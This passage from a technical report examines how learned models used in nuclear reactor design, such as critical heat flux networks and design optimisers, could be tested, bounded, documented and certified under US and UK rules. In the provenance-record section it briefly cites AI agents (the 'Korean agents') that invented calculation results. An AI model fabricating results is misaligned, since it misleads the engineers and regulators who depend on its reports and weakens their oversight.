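Here Nu measures how well the fluid cools the wall, Re is the Reynolds number and Pr depends on the type of fluid. The formula has only three fitted numbers. An engineer can see that doubling the flow multiplies the cooling by 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.74, and ask whether that is reasonable. To learn the same thing about a neural network, the engineer would have to run it many times.

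| | Correlation | Look-up table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted numbers | A few to a few dozen | Thousands of entries | Often thousands or more |
| Stated range | Normally published with the formula | The edges of the table | None, unless the developers supply one |
| Between measurements | A smooth trend that engineers can read | Interpolation between neighbouring entries | Usually smooth, but may contain unexpected bumps |
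| Outside the data | The same trend continues, sometimes to absurd values | No entry | Hard to predict without running it |

The number of parameters is a poor way to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. A network with five inputs and three hidden layers of 64 units has 8,769 fitted numbers, but a look-up table can also have thousands. It matters more that each entry in the table applies to one set of conditions, so an engineer can compare it with nearby measurements and correct it without changing distant entries. Retraining a network to fix one error can change its predictions everywhere. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, warns that such a change is likely to introduce new errors.

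Adelard also warns that an AI model's output can vary erratically between tested inputs, with defects far from the boundaries where testers would look. This is a serious problem for images and video, which have an enormous number of possible inputs, but it is much easier to deal with when a network has only five inputs. Choosing 50 values for each gives 312.5 million combinations, and an ordinary computer can run a small network on all of them. Engineers could then search the results for sudden jumps or for trends that contradict physics. An applicant could even submit a table of the network's predictions instead of the network, giving reviewers a format they have used for decades.

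The comparison with correlations is partly right. For a small model with a few inputs, opacity probably matters less than which experiments the model has matched. Fuel vendors normally fit their correlations to tests on electrically heated bundles that resemble the fuel they sell, and they state the range that the tests covered. A network fitted to the same tests, with the same limits on its use, would deserve much of the same trust, but a network or correlation fitted only to tests on tubes would not.

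The argument is weakest for conditions outside the range of the data. Correlations can be badly wrong there too, and some predict a negative critical heat flux. But an engineer can usually see from the formula how a correlation's predictions will change outside that range, whereas a network's predictions there depend on details of its design and training that nobody chose with those conditions in mind.

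### Estimating a learned model's uncertainty

An applicant could try to solve this by attaching an uncertainty to each prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) covers several methods, including ensembles, Gaussian processes and conformal prediction.

Engineers train an ensemble of networks of the same kind from different random starting points, and treat the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* reports results from 20 such training runs. For the pure networks, the 95% interval across runs extended about 3% to 9% on either side of the average for each performance measure.

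The spread measures how much the networks' predictions differ from each other, not how wrong they are. Twenty networks with the same design and training data can all make the same error. If none of the training tubes contained a spacer grid (a frame that holds fuel rods apart and stirs the water), no network could have learned what a grid does, and all 20 might give nearly the same wrong answer.

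**Gaussian processes.** This method, which the Oak Ridge team used in its surrogate, also gives an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. With a single exact measurement, the standard deviation at distance d is

s = s₀ √[1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)]

where s₀ is the uncertainty far from any data and ℓ is the distance over which the quantity typically varies. At half of ℓ from the measurement, s is 47% of s₀. At twice ℓ it is 99%, and beyond that it hardly grows, however strange the new conditions are. Engineers usually estimate both s₀ and ℓ from the existing data. If boiling changes abruptly just outside the tested range, the fitted values will make the uncertainty too small.

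In conformal prediction, engineers set aside some measurements, calculate the model's error on each, and use one of the larger errors as the margin for new predictions. With 1,000 measurements and a 95% target, they use the 951st smallest error. The method works with any model and needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. But it assumes that the new case comes from the same population as the measurements, which is doubtful for an unfamiliar design.

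The 95% is also an average over that population. If the margin works 99% of the time in the common conditions that make up 90% of cases, it could work only 59% of the time in the remaining 10% and still average 95%. Accidents are more likely to fall in the rare group.

Conformal prediction also gives a weaker guarantee than the 59-run rule for accident calculations. It can set a 95% margin from only 19 measurements by taking the largest error. But there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that all 19 errors fall below the true 95% level, making the margin too small. The 59-run rule keeps this chance below 5%. A "95%" margin from conformal prediction therefore does not provide the "95% confidence of at least 95%" that American reviewers expect.

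These methods also use only the inputs that engineers give them, and those inputs may not show that a channel has a different shape from the ones in the training data. For example, an engineer can describe the gap between four fuel rods by an equivalent diameter, such as 12 mm, and enter it into a model trained on data from tubes. If the pressure, flow and diameter all lie in the middle of the database, they would pass a range check and a Gaussian process would give a small uncertainty, even though the channel is not a tube.

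Adelard concludes that nobody should treat a model's confidence value as a probability or use it in a reliability calculation. That seems right for a score that a network learned to produce alongside its answer, but it is too strict for conformal prediction within a well-tested range, where the method has a mathematical guarantee. *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combines such estimates with hybrid models. The estimates should help find conditions that need more experiments, but they can't replace an experiment on a new shape.

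### What regulators have concluded

In their 2024 paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also judge most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. Nuclear-specific standards are unlikely soon, because AI changes faster than committees can agree on them. The three regulators advise using the simplest suitable technology, and relying on the surrounding system where the AI's reliability is unknown.

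A critical heat flux model doesn't fit the regulators' description perfectly, because it has errors of various sizes rather than failing on demand as a valve does. Analysts can measure how those errors are distributed wherever they have experimental data. The regulators' conclusion applies more fully to an AI component that acts in a running plant, or to a learned model used in conditions where nobody has measured its errors.

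Adelard reached a similar view two years later. It considers the difficulties of specifying and testing AI "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications, and concludes that an AI component can't feasibly match the reliability of conventional software. In Britain, the case for a computer-based safety system normally has two parts. The developer shows that it followed good practice at every stage, and independent assessors then build confidence in the finished product. Adelard sees problems with both. Good practice for developing AI is still unsettled, and developers can't trace how a requirement became a particular set of weights. The assessors can often do little except test the model from outside.

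A small neural network that predicts critical heat flux may well count as one of the "simplest applications", since it has few inputs and experiments provide the correct values. A model that predicts temperatures throughout an accident would be much harder to justify.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) summarises the commissioned research and reports on a sandbox in which regulators and companies worked through realistic uses of AI before anyone applied for approval. According to ONR, researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences. But ONR also sees signs that a suitable architecture could make some systems containing AI demonstrably safe. Both can be true, because a system can be safe even if nobody can show that one of its components is reliable. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and ONR will judge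 any real application separately.

On a plain reading, the software controls in Appendix T of the NRC's July 2026 proposal would cover a neural network inside a core-analysis program. These controls would help reviewers confirm which version an applicant used, but they wouldn't show how often that version is wrong. ONR plans to review its sandbox cases again with the companies in early 2027.

### Counting trials without a failure

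By the same reasoning as the 59-run rule, finding all n independently chosen flaws gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p if (1 − p)ⁿ is below 5%.

To show with 95% confidence that a system detects at least 90% of flaws, testers need at least 29 flaws, and the system must find them all. A system with a 90% detection rate would find 28 out of 28 with probability 0.9²⁸, or 0.052, which is just too high, and 29 out of 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or 0.047. Finding 28 out of 29 is not enough. To allow for one miss, testers would have to plan in advance to use 46 flaws, and the system would have to find 45.

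The same arithmetic requires many trials for the low failure rates that engineers want from important safety equipment. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure (0.9999²⁹⁹⁵⁶ = 0.05). In general, n trials without a failure show that the failure probability is below about 3/n.

The evaluation of the critical heat flux models installed in CTF used 1,216 tube measurements that the developers had held back from training. Even if a model had stayed within its allowed error on every one, the result would only support a claim that its failure probability is below about 1 in 400. Testing on the whole critical heat flux database, which took experimenters 60 years to collect, would lower that limit to about 1 in 8,200 but leave no data for training.

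The trials also have to resemble real use. Thirty thousand tests in straight tubes provide little evidence about a tapered channel, and thousands of photographs of one weld may count as only one trial. Testers also can't keep trying new versions until one passes. A model that detects exactly 90% of flaws has a 4.7% chance of finding all 29 in a test. If a team tested 20 such models, each on its own set of 29 flaws, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one passed.

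Retraining increases the testing required. Adelard notes that even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the resulting model, so developers should expect to revalidate it completely after any such change. A team that had completed 30,000 trials without a failure would have to repeat them after a single update.

### The weld radiographs

One of ONR's sandbox cases used the more modest target. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, want to use AI to inspect X-ray images of welds. If an inspection misses a pore or a place where the metal didn't fuse, radioactive material could eventually leak.

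One learned model would search radiographs for defects, and another would classify each defect as actionable or acceptable. A qualified radiographer would review every film on which the models found an actionable defect, but only a sample of the rest. The target is a 90% chance of detecting actionable defects, at 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. The developers would freeze both models after training so that they didn't change in use.

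Twenty-nine test flaws could meet this target only under favourable assumptions. Both models must handle an actionable defect correctly. If each succeeds 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both succeed only 81% of the time, so each would need about 95% for the pair to reach 90%. Each kind of defect also needs its own test, because a set of 29 might contain 25 pores and only four places where the metal failed to fuse, too few to show much about how the models perform on fusion defects. ONR points out that good manufacturing makes real defects scarce, so the developers may need to consider synthetic images or images from other applications.

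The developers train and test the models only on images of defects. A program that reported a defect in every image would find 29 out of 29 and pass, but the radiographer would still have to review every film. The developers also need a target for false alarms, which they can measure only on sound welds.

If a radiographer checks only a small sample of the films the system clears, most of the defects it missed will stay undetected. Suppose that 1,000 films contain actionable defects and the system finds 900. A radiographer who reviews a tenth of the cleared films and makes no mistakes would still leave about 90 of the defective films undetected. Reading all of the cleared films and catching 90% of the remaining defects would leave only about ten. The actual number left would probably be higher than ten, because faint defects are hard for both people and programs to see. But ONR's participants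 estimated a saving of about £20 million for a typical new power station, and much of that presumably comes from having people read fewer films.

A detection rate of 90% can still be acceptable because other controls during manufacture and operation also reduce the chance that a bad weld causes a leak. ONR found no fundamental reason the approach would be incompatible with British regulation, but it left open whether a finished system would meet the requirements.

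### Relying less on the learned model

Adelard describes three arguments an applicant could make when it can't show that an AI component is reliable: a failure would do no harm, another part of the system would catch it, or the AI would remove larger risks than it introduces. In design work, the first two lead to practical ways to use a learned model without asking reviewers to trust it completely.

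Conventional software can limit how much a learned model changes a calculation. For example, an applicant could let a neural network raise the critical heat flux predicted by an established correlation by at most 5%. If the correlation gave 2,000 kilowatts per square metre, the program would never use more than 2,100, whatever the network produced. Engineers could then test whether the plant remained safe at the top of the range.

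The bound also limits the network's benefit. If the network could only lower the correlation's prediction, it would add caution but could never justify more power. As Adelard points out, a random number generator with the same bounds would be just as safe, so a British applicant would also have to show that the network improved on conventional alternatives. The bound also depends on the correlation being valid, and both models may be invalid for a fuel bundle with an unfamiliar shape.

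An applicant can use a learned model to search through designs and a conventional physics code to verify the result. Adelard finds this use of AI easier to justify, even when the model is often wrong, because the search has to find only one good design, as long as the evaluation can identify it. The safety case then depends on the physics code, and the learned model's failure rate mainly affects how much computing time the team wastes.

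Rerunning the physics code is a weaker check for critical heat flux, because the code itself needs a fitted model to predict it. If that model is the same network, rerunning the code doesn't test the network. An engineer could switch to Groeneveld's lookup table, but it came from the same database as the networks trained on tube data. A vendor's correlation from tests on real rod bundles would be a better check, and a new bundle test would be better still.

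An independent system can prevent harm when the learned model is wrong. In another of ONR's sandbox cases, on sorting radioactive waste, a learned model visually identifies particular items with a detection rate of about 80%. A conventional gamma-ray detector then checks whether those items are radioactive. The existing manual process makes no sorting errors, and the developers want to match that accuracy while sorting faster.

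The gamma-ray detector fails in different ways from the camera, as an independent check must. If it examines only the items the model picked out, however, it can correct false alarms but can't find items the model missed. Engineers would need to measure the remaining waste too.

A reactor's shutdown system can have a similar weakness if engineers calculate the temperature or power at which it acts from the same critical heat flux model that they used to set the normal operating limit. A model that overestimates the critical heat flux would then allow the fuel to run too hot and make the shutdown system act too late, even if the sensors and control rods worked perfectly. An applicant could avoid this by calculating the shutdown settings with a correlation based on bundle tests and using the neural network only to plan normal operation.

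## What a safety case must record and trace

Traceability is the ability to follow each safety claim back to its requirement, calculation, data and responsible person. For example, if an applicant plans normal operation with a neural network but sets the shutdown temperature with a correlation, reviewers must be able to tell which model produced which number. Nuclear regulators required traceability long before anyone used AI to design a core. An applicant whose design came from a learned search can meet most of their requirements, but has trouble with those that call for the reason behind a choice.

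### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the plant that could be false, such as "the fuel stays below 1,600 °C if the helium stops circulating". Evidence is a test result, a calculation or a record, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each directly. The claim about the fuel needs at least three smaller claims: that the decay heat is no higher than the analysts assumed, that they correctly calculated how heat leaves the fuel, and that the fuel holds in its radioactivity up to 1,600 °C.

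The argument, meaning the reasoning that links evidence to a claim, is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Even a good heated test of a straight channel supports a claim about a tapered channel only if the taper makes little difference to the cooling. If the applicant writes that assumption down, a reviewer can challenge it. American safety analysis reports follow a standard list of chapters rather than a tree of claims, so reviewers often have to make these connections themselves.

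Engineers also need to trace forwards, from a piece of data to everything that depends on it. Suppose a laboratory finds that the published conductivity of a fuel is 10% too high. The applicant then has to find every calculation that used that value. If someone trained a surrogate model on simulations that used the value, the applicant should also identify that surrogate and every design it helped to select.

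### One claim, followed twice

In a hypothetical helium-cooled reactor, the limit on fuel temperature is 1,600 °C. Analysts calculate a peak of 1,480 °C in the worst accident and add 70 °C for uncertainty, which leaves a margin of 50 °C. The table traces this claim for a channel drawn by an engineer and for one selected by a learned search.

| Link | Straight channel from an engineer | Tapered channel from a learned search |
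|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Fuel below 1,600 °C, from heating tests on the fuel | The same |
| Design feature | Radius of 8 mm, with a note that 7 mm cooled too little and 9 mm left too little fuel | Nine radii, with a note that names an optimiser run |
| Calculation | Peak of 1,480 °C, plus 70 °C | The same calculation on the tapered shape |
| Input data | Conductivity from irradiated samples, heat from a neutron code | The same |
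| Code version | One frozen version of a flow code | The same for the final calculation, but perhaps no copy of the surrogate that steered the search |
| Test | A heated channel of the same shape | None, unless the applicant commissions one |
| Signature | Designer, checker and approver | The engineer who picked the run, a checker and an approver |

The missing test has little to do with AI. An engineer who drew the same taper by hand would also need a new one.

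The nine radii lack a reason because a search chose them, and this would be true even if the optimiser had learned nothing. The note traces the radii to the search's objective, which may be unrelated to the claim. The Oak Ridge team, for example, scored its core on how even the fuel temperature was in steady operation. That score can't be used to explain what a taper does in an accident. The engineer who picked the run can honestly sign that it produced these radii and that the final calculation is correct, but not that the core needs any particular radius.

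The temperature claim can still be supported despite this gap, because the final calculation and a test can show that the fuel stays below 1,600 °C whatever the reason for the shape. Most American documentation rules concern claims of this kind.

### What American applicants have to record

An application for a construction permit has to describe the preliminary design. *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor), lists what the description includes: the main design criteria, the design bases, how the two relate, and enough about materials, layout and approximate dimensions to show that the final design will conform.

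Legally, a part's "design bases" are only the functions it must perform and the values, or ranges of values, that designers chose as bounds for it. For the channel, these might be "remove 11 kilowatts" and "keep the fuel below 1,600 °C". The term doesn't cover the designer's reasons for preferring a taper to a straight hole, so an applicant could state the design bases fully without mentioning an optimiser.

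NRC staff also write a safety evaluation report that gives the basis for their findings, as the agency explained when it proposed changes to its rules (NRC, 1998).

NRC's *Appendix B to Part 50*, the quality assurance rule that also requires independent design checks, dates from 1970 and applies to every activity that affects a safety-related function, including design and purchasing. Several of its criteria bear on AI tools:

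- Criterion I lets an applicant delegate work to "contractors, agents, or consultants" but not the responsibility for it, and requires written authority and duties for everyone involved. In 1970 an agent was a person or a firm. A language-model agent can't hold authority in this sense, so the applicant should name a person for each decision that the agent makes.
- Under Criterion VI, authorised people must review and approve documents and every change to them. In a licensed project, someone would have had to approve each of the 27 versions of the Korean agents' report before engineers used it.
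- Criterion VII covers purchased services. The applicant has to evaluate the supplier where appropriate and obtain objective evidence of quality.
- Criterion XVI requires the applicant to find the cause of any serious defect and prevent a repeat, which is hard if nobody knows which model version produced the defect.
- Criterion XVII requires enough records to provide evidence of activities affecting quality. They must be identifiable and retrievable, and they include the qualifications of people, procedures and equipment.

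None of these criteria explicitly requires a log of an optimiser's run. But an applicant must also describe how it will satisfy Appendix B, according to NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, and NRC reviewers check that description criterion by criterion. Carrying out the quality assurance programme is then a condition of the operating licence (NRC, 2016). If the applicant commits in its description to keeping optimiser logs, the NRC can enforce that commitment. The NRC could therefore obtain these records without writing a new rule, if its reviewers ask for them.

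### Qualifying the software

Most American applicants meet Appendix B by following NQA-1, a quality standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It gives engineers two ways to use a computer program in a design analysis. They can verify the program in advance, by showing that it solves its equations correctly and that the equations suit the problem, and then control its versions. Or they can verify the program's results each time they use it.

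The second option suits an optimiser well, because engineers can check the chosen design with a program they have verified. It suits a surrogate much less well if the applicant uses its predictions as evidence for thousands of accident conditions, because checking each prediction would take as long as running the full physics code.

NQA-1 also calls for a design analysis to be detailed enough that a qualified person can follow and check it without asking whoever wrote it, since that person may have retired. An analysis drafted by a language model can meet this requirement if it gives its purpose, assumptions, inputs, code version and results, but a neural network's prediction alone can't.

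Much engineering software comes from companies that don't run a nuclear quality programme. Before using it for safety-related work, the buyer has to "dedicate" it by gathering enough evidence to treat it as equivalent to a product made under Appendix B. The buyer identifies the characteristics that matter, which for a flow code could be its version, its range of use and its error on a set of known problems. The buyer then confirms them through its own tests, a survey of the supplier's controls, inspection at the supplier's premises, or the product's record in use.

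A small neural network in a fixed file could go through this process, although the tests would have to cover the conditions in which engineers intend to use it. A general-purpose language model on a supplier's servers would probably fail at the start, because the buyer can't hold the version fixed and the supplier has little reason to let a reactor company inspect how it trains a model for millions of customers. Applicants can avoid the problem by dedicating the physics code that checks the design and treating the language model as a source of proposals.

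### What British inspectors look for

Under ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, a safety case should support its claims and arguments with evidence, and identify its optimistic and uncertain parts as well as its strengths. ONR's separate guide on safety cases develops the same points. Inspectors also expect applicants, under the principles, to follow quality procedures when developing the models and data behind a safety analysis, to document them well enough for review, and to test how sensitive the results are to the assumptions.

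A company that buys a design or a tool also has to be an "intelligent customer", which means being able to specify the work, set suitable standards for it, supervise it and judge the result. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study ONR commissioned, reproduces this definition and concludes that a company could meet it with a black box in its plant. The same should be true of a black box in its design office, as long as the company's own engineers can judge the output.

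None of the American or British demands names optimisers, so how far they extend to a design tool is a matter of interpretation. The following reading seems the most natural:

| Demand | Does it reach the design tool? | Does it reach the design? |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a US application | Only if the safety analysis relies on the tool | Yes |
| Appendix B | Through the people, purchases and procedures around it | Yes |
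| NQA-1 software controls | Yes, unless engineers verify each result | Yes, through the design analysis |
| Dedication | Yes, for bought software that safety-related analysis relies on | No |
| ONR's principles on models and data | Yes, if its results support the safety analysis | Yes |
| ALARP | Yes, through its objective and the options it rejected | Yes |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Only if the safety analysis report describes it as a method | Yes |

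### Why the applicant rejected safer options

ALARP is the clearest case in which British law requires a reason for a choice. The applicant must reduce risk until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Meeting a numerical limit is not enough if a safer option was reasonably practicable.

Optimisers commonly treat a safety limit as pass or fail, which conflicts with this. Suppose a program maximises fuel life and rejects any design whose peak temperature, including uncertainty, exceeds 1,600 °C. Design A lasts 1,500 days and reaches 1,595 °C. Design B lasts 1,499 days and reaches 1,495 °C. The program picks A because it ranks the designs that meet the limit only by fuel life. An American applicant could defend A by showing that it meets the limit, but a British applicant would have to explain why one more day of fuel life, less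 than 0.1% of the total, justified a peak temperature 100 °C higher.

The team could instead subtract 0.1 days from the score for every degree of peak temperature. B would then gain 10 days relative to A and win easily. But the 0.1 is a judgement about how much fuel life a cooler core is worth, and the team would have to defend it in the safety case. A cooler peak doesn't necessarily lower the risk. If the fuel holds in its radioactivity equally well at 1,495 °C and 1,595 °C, the cooler peak only adds margin for error.

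The study for ONR quotes one of the regulator's fundamental principles, that protection "must be optimised to provide the highest level of safety that is reasonably practicable". An optimiser's log of rejected designs can help to support a claim that a design meets this principle, but it contains only designs within the search. The Oak Ridge program could change the width of a channel but not the fuel or the coolant, so people would still have to compare the core with safer concepts that the program could not propose.

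American law contains a narrower idea with a similar name, ALARA, under which operators keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. The final Part 53 rule doesn't use the term, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its radiation protection rules and rely more on explicit numerical limits, according to Power Magazine. If that proposal becomes final, American applicants will have one fewer occasion to explain why they didn't reduce doses below the limit.

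### Changing the plant decades later

American operators also need the reasons behind a design to judge whether they can change a plant without first getting the NRC's approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a change needs approval if, for example, it would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident, exceed a design-basis limit for a barrier such as the cladding, or depart from an evaluation method in the safety analysis report. *Plans for Final Rule* (Travers, 1999) set out the revisions that clarified when a change needs the operator's evaluation and when it needs the NRC's approval.

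To apply these tests, an engineer has to know what the original feature was for. NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A* therefore requires the operator to keep appropriate design records for important equipment throughout the life of the unit. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC has proposed extending licence renewals from 20 to 40 years, so an operator with a 40-year licence and one renewal could have to keep these records for 80 years.

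Suppose that in year 30 the company that printed the fuel blocks closes, and the new supplier can't make channels with a radius below 6 mm, so the operator wants to widen a 5 mm section near the inlet. A human designer might have noted that the section was narrow to push helium towards hotter channels. If an optimiser produced the shape, the only record might be "run 37". The operator would then have to work out which analyses the change could affect, and in the worst case repeat all of them.

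The original team could prevent much of this by changing each radius slightly and recording the effect. The Oak Ridge core has 81 radii and each detailed flow calculation took about two hours, so 81 extra runs would take about a week if done one after another. Radii can also matter in combination, and testing all 3,240 pairs would take about 270 days, though a team with more computers could run many at once. These figures cover only steady operation, but they suggest that a basic record of what each dimension does would cost little compared with building a reactor.

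Human designers have left gaps like this too. In 1996, after problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC asked the operators of American power reactors how they knew that their plants still matched their design bases. When an optimiser produces the design, though, the team knows from the start that nobody will remember the reasons for it.

The rule on evaluation methods also raises the question of whether retraining a neural network counts as a departure from the method. NRC comments on the guidance for 50.59 include an example in which the same method ran on two kinds of computer and the results differed by less than 1%, the margin of error for that type of calculation. The operator needed no approval because the results were essentially the same. A retrained network could pass such a test if its predictions changed by an average of 0.5% over 1,000 conditions, even if they changed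 by 8% in the most severe accident. The comparison should therefore cover the accidents that come closest to a limit.

The July 2026 proposal would let operators change methods without the NRC review that the present rule requires, provided that they adopted an acceptable programme for verification, validation and quantifying uncertainty. The requirements for that programme would go in a new section, 10 CFR 50.221, according to *Risk-Informing 10 CFR 50.59 and Allowing Flexibility for Changes to Methods*, a meeting notice from TRTR, an association of research-reactor operators. Operators could also use quantitative risk results to show that a change was minimal. The proposal could be a sensible way to handle models that improve every year. But the operator's own records might then be the only account of why a retrained model was acceptable, so their quality would matter more than it does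 now.

### What a provenance record should hold

A provenance record is a log of how a design came about. No nuclear rule prescribes one for AI tools, but ALARP, 50.59 and the ordinary need to trace errors together suggest what it should contain:

- The objective, as an exact formula with its weights, and the name of the person who chose them. If the team tried several weights, as in the study of refuelling patterns, a reviewer would want to see what the others produced.
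- The constraints, including any that engineers considered and left out, so that a reviewer can spot a gap like the one that let the Tennessee search misplace a moderator.
- The training data, with the version of the physics code that produced them and any points that someone removed.
- The model version, which means the file of fitted numbers itself, as well as the software libraries and the type of computer.
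- The random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, and how many seeds the team tried. Reviewers need that number to judge how far selection may have flattered the winner.
- The rejected candidates and their scores.
- The human decisions, such as who stopped the search, who relaxed a limit halfway through, and why the team preferred the winner to the runner-up.

Storage limits do not justify discarding the rejected candidates. A core described by 81 radii takes up 648 bytes at 8 bytes per radius, so 10,000 of them take up about 6.5 megabytes. The temperature fields from detailed simulations are much larger, but a team can recalculate those if it keeps the inputs.

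The libraries matter because a bug in them can affect a model without anyone noticing. According to the study for ONR, fixing a fault in the training software could change how the model performs, and the study leaves open whether developers should then retrain the model. A team that didn't record its library versions couldn't tell whether its software had the fault.

The record should come from the software that ran the calculations, not from an AI agent's description of them. An automatic log of every code start would have shown at once that the Korean agents had invented results, whereas the agents' own summary might have repeated those results.

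### Models that nobody can rerun

Some of these items are unavailable when the model runs on a supplier's servers. The supplier may retire the model within a year or two, or change it without changing its name. Most language models also generate text partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, the same question can produce different answers, because the servers may group requests differently each time, which changes the rounding in their calculations.

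Small numerical differences are usually harmless in a physics code, as in the NRC's example of two computers that agreed within 1%, but they can grow in a search. Suppose two candidates score 950.1 °C and 950.2 °C, and a change in rounding reverses their order. The search then continues from the other candidate and may finish with a very different core. An applicant therefore can't expect to reproduce a design years later by rerunning the search with the same program and seed, unless it has also preserved the computing environment.

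One response is that nobody can rerun a human designer either. This is a good reply for design proposals, because engineers can archive the design and rerun the physics code that evaluates it. The temperature claim then doesn't depend on where the shape came from. If the supplier's model is no longer available, engineers lose only the ability to find out what it would have proposed under a different objective.

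If an applicant's only evidence for a peak temperature is the output of a hosted model that no longer exists, no checker can repeat the calculation, and an operator can't apply the same method to a modified plant. An applicant that wants to use a learned model's output as evidence should keep a copy of the model and everything needed to run it.

Even for proposals, the applicant should keep the prompts, the answers, the dates and whatever version label the supplier gives. If someone later discovers that the model used a radius in place of a diameter, the applicant can use these records to look for other designs with the same mistake.

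### What the regulators' own studies found

In June 2023, the NRC began assessing whether its regulations and guidance were adequate for AI. Southwest Research Institute carried out the assessment, examining more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the NRC, the October 2024 report found the framework "generally sufficient to accommodate" AI, though clearer guidance could help in some areas.

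This finding is reasonable for the regulations as a whole, but a framework can accommodate AI simply because nothing in it prevents AI's use. Appendix B accommodates an optimiser in this way, so an applicant can't tell from its text whether to keep the rejected candidates. The assessment also covered everything the NRC regulates and left questions about particular applications to future work.

The NRC's page on the assessment now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in most places where it would once have used "AI", so anyone searching the agency's website should try both terms. This is a small example of why records have to be retrievable as well as complete. The report is only two years old, and a reactor's design records may have to last for 80 years.

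The 2021 study for ONR reached a similar view of the British system. It found the Safety Assessment Principles strong but concluded that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI. It also called for new guidance on data. Most usefully, it distinguished understanding why a system took a particular action from understanding the system well enough to predict what it will do with a given input. It judged neither kind of understanding feasible for most commercial AI products.

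British principles repeatedly require a company to understand its plant. Under one of them, the company's experts should have a detailed and current understanding of the safety and design of its facilities. The study suggests that for AI components this may require fully explainable AI, but it is mainly about AI that operates in a plant, such as robots and aids for operators. When AI only designs a part, the plant contains metal and helium, and engineers can use physics to predict how these will behave even if they can't explain how the network arrived at the part's shape. So for a passive part such as a fuel channel, the company can have the understanding that the principle requires without an explainable design tool.

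### How the rules are changing

Part 53, the newest American framework, retains the basic duty to keep records. When it took effect, the NRC amended Appendix B to explicitly cover Part 53 applicants, who must turn their "functional design criteria" into specifications and drawings, as others do with their design bases.

Part 53 changes what applicants have to trace. Campbell explains that probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be, mostly plays a supporting role under the older routes. Under Part 53 it is central to deciding which equipment counts as safety-related, and the NRC expects it to cover the risks from novel fuels, coolants and configurations. An applicant will need to trace the source of every failure rate as well as every temperature. For a new kind of part without operating history, that source may be someone's estimate.

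Other changes move some of the records outside the applicant's own files. According to FedScoop, some commenters objected that the federal test data allowed under the October 2026 rule could be classified. If it were, outsiders could not trace the evidence. Appendix T in the July proposal would also remove NRC oversight of some suppliers, according to Nuclear News. If one of those suppliers used AI to design a pump, the NRC might see only the buyer's records.

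These proposals are not yet law. According to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the president's deadline for final rules is 18 months from May 2025, or November 2026. The commission expects to finish the licensing rule a few months later.

In Britain, the government accepted all 47 of the nuclear taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026), in which ONR explains its response, summarises the taskforce's finding that safety cases had grown longer and more complex and that the system had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. Under *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the government rather than individual regulators would define the tolerable level of risk, so that companies and inspectors could apply ALARP more proportionately. That could settle some arguments about how much to spend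 on safety. Applicants would still have to compare options, and this would be harder to avoid when a program has already scored thousands of them.

Safety cases can get shorter while provenance records get longer, because the two serve different readers. Plant operators need a few pages on why this core is safe and which alternatives came close. The 10,000 scored candidates can stay in an archive, where an inspector with a question, or an engineer planning a change in 2060, can find them.

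## The kinds of explanation certification could require

An engineer in 2060 could learn from a provenance record which program proposed a core and who selected it, but not why the core is safe. People use "explanation" for both kinds of information and for at least two others. The US Department of Energy's promise of "explainable AI" is therefore unclear until someone specifies what the AI has to explain and to whom.

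Suppose a reviewer asks why a helium channel has a radius of 9 mm halfway up a core. The design team could give four truthful answers:

- The physical explanation is that the core produces most of its heat there, and a wider channel keeps the fuel cooler.
- The explanation of the choice is that, among the candidates that met every limit, this one made the fuel last longest. A 10 mm channel would have cost 12 days of fuel life.
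- The explanation of the model is that a surrogate predicted an acceptable temperature for this shape, and its prediction depended mostly on the local power and the flow of helium.
- The history is that an engineer ran an optimiser with a particular objective one Tuesday and picked candidate 4,112 out of 10,000.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that machine-learning researchers normally use "explanation" for how a model works rather than how the world works. Nuclear reviewers mostly want the second kind of explanation, which covers how the reactor would behave. An applicant could have a perfect record of how the AI searched for the design and still not know whether the fuel stays cool.

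| Explanation | Who mainly needs it | Do present rules require it? | Can an applicant supply it if the model is opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Reviewers and operators | Yes, through the safety case | Yes, from physics codes and tests |
| Choice | British inspectors, and anyone who later changes the plant | In Britain, through ALARP; only to a limited extent in the United States | Yes, if the team kept the rejected candidates |
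| Model | Developers, and checkers who rely on its predictions | Not by name | Only approximately |
| History | Auditors, and investigators after a defect | In part, through quality assurance records | Yes, if software logged it at the time |

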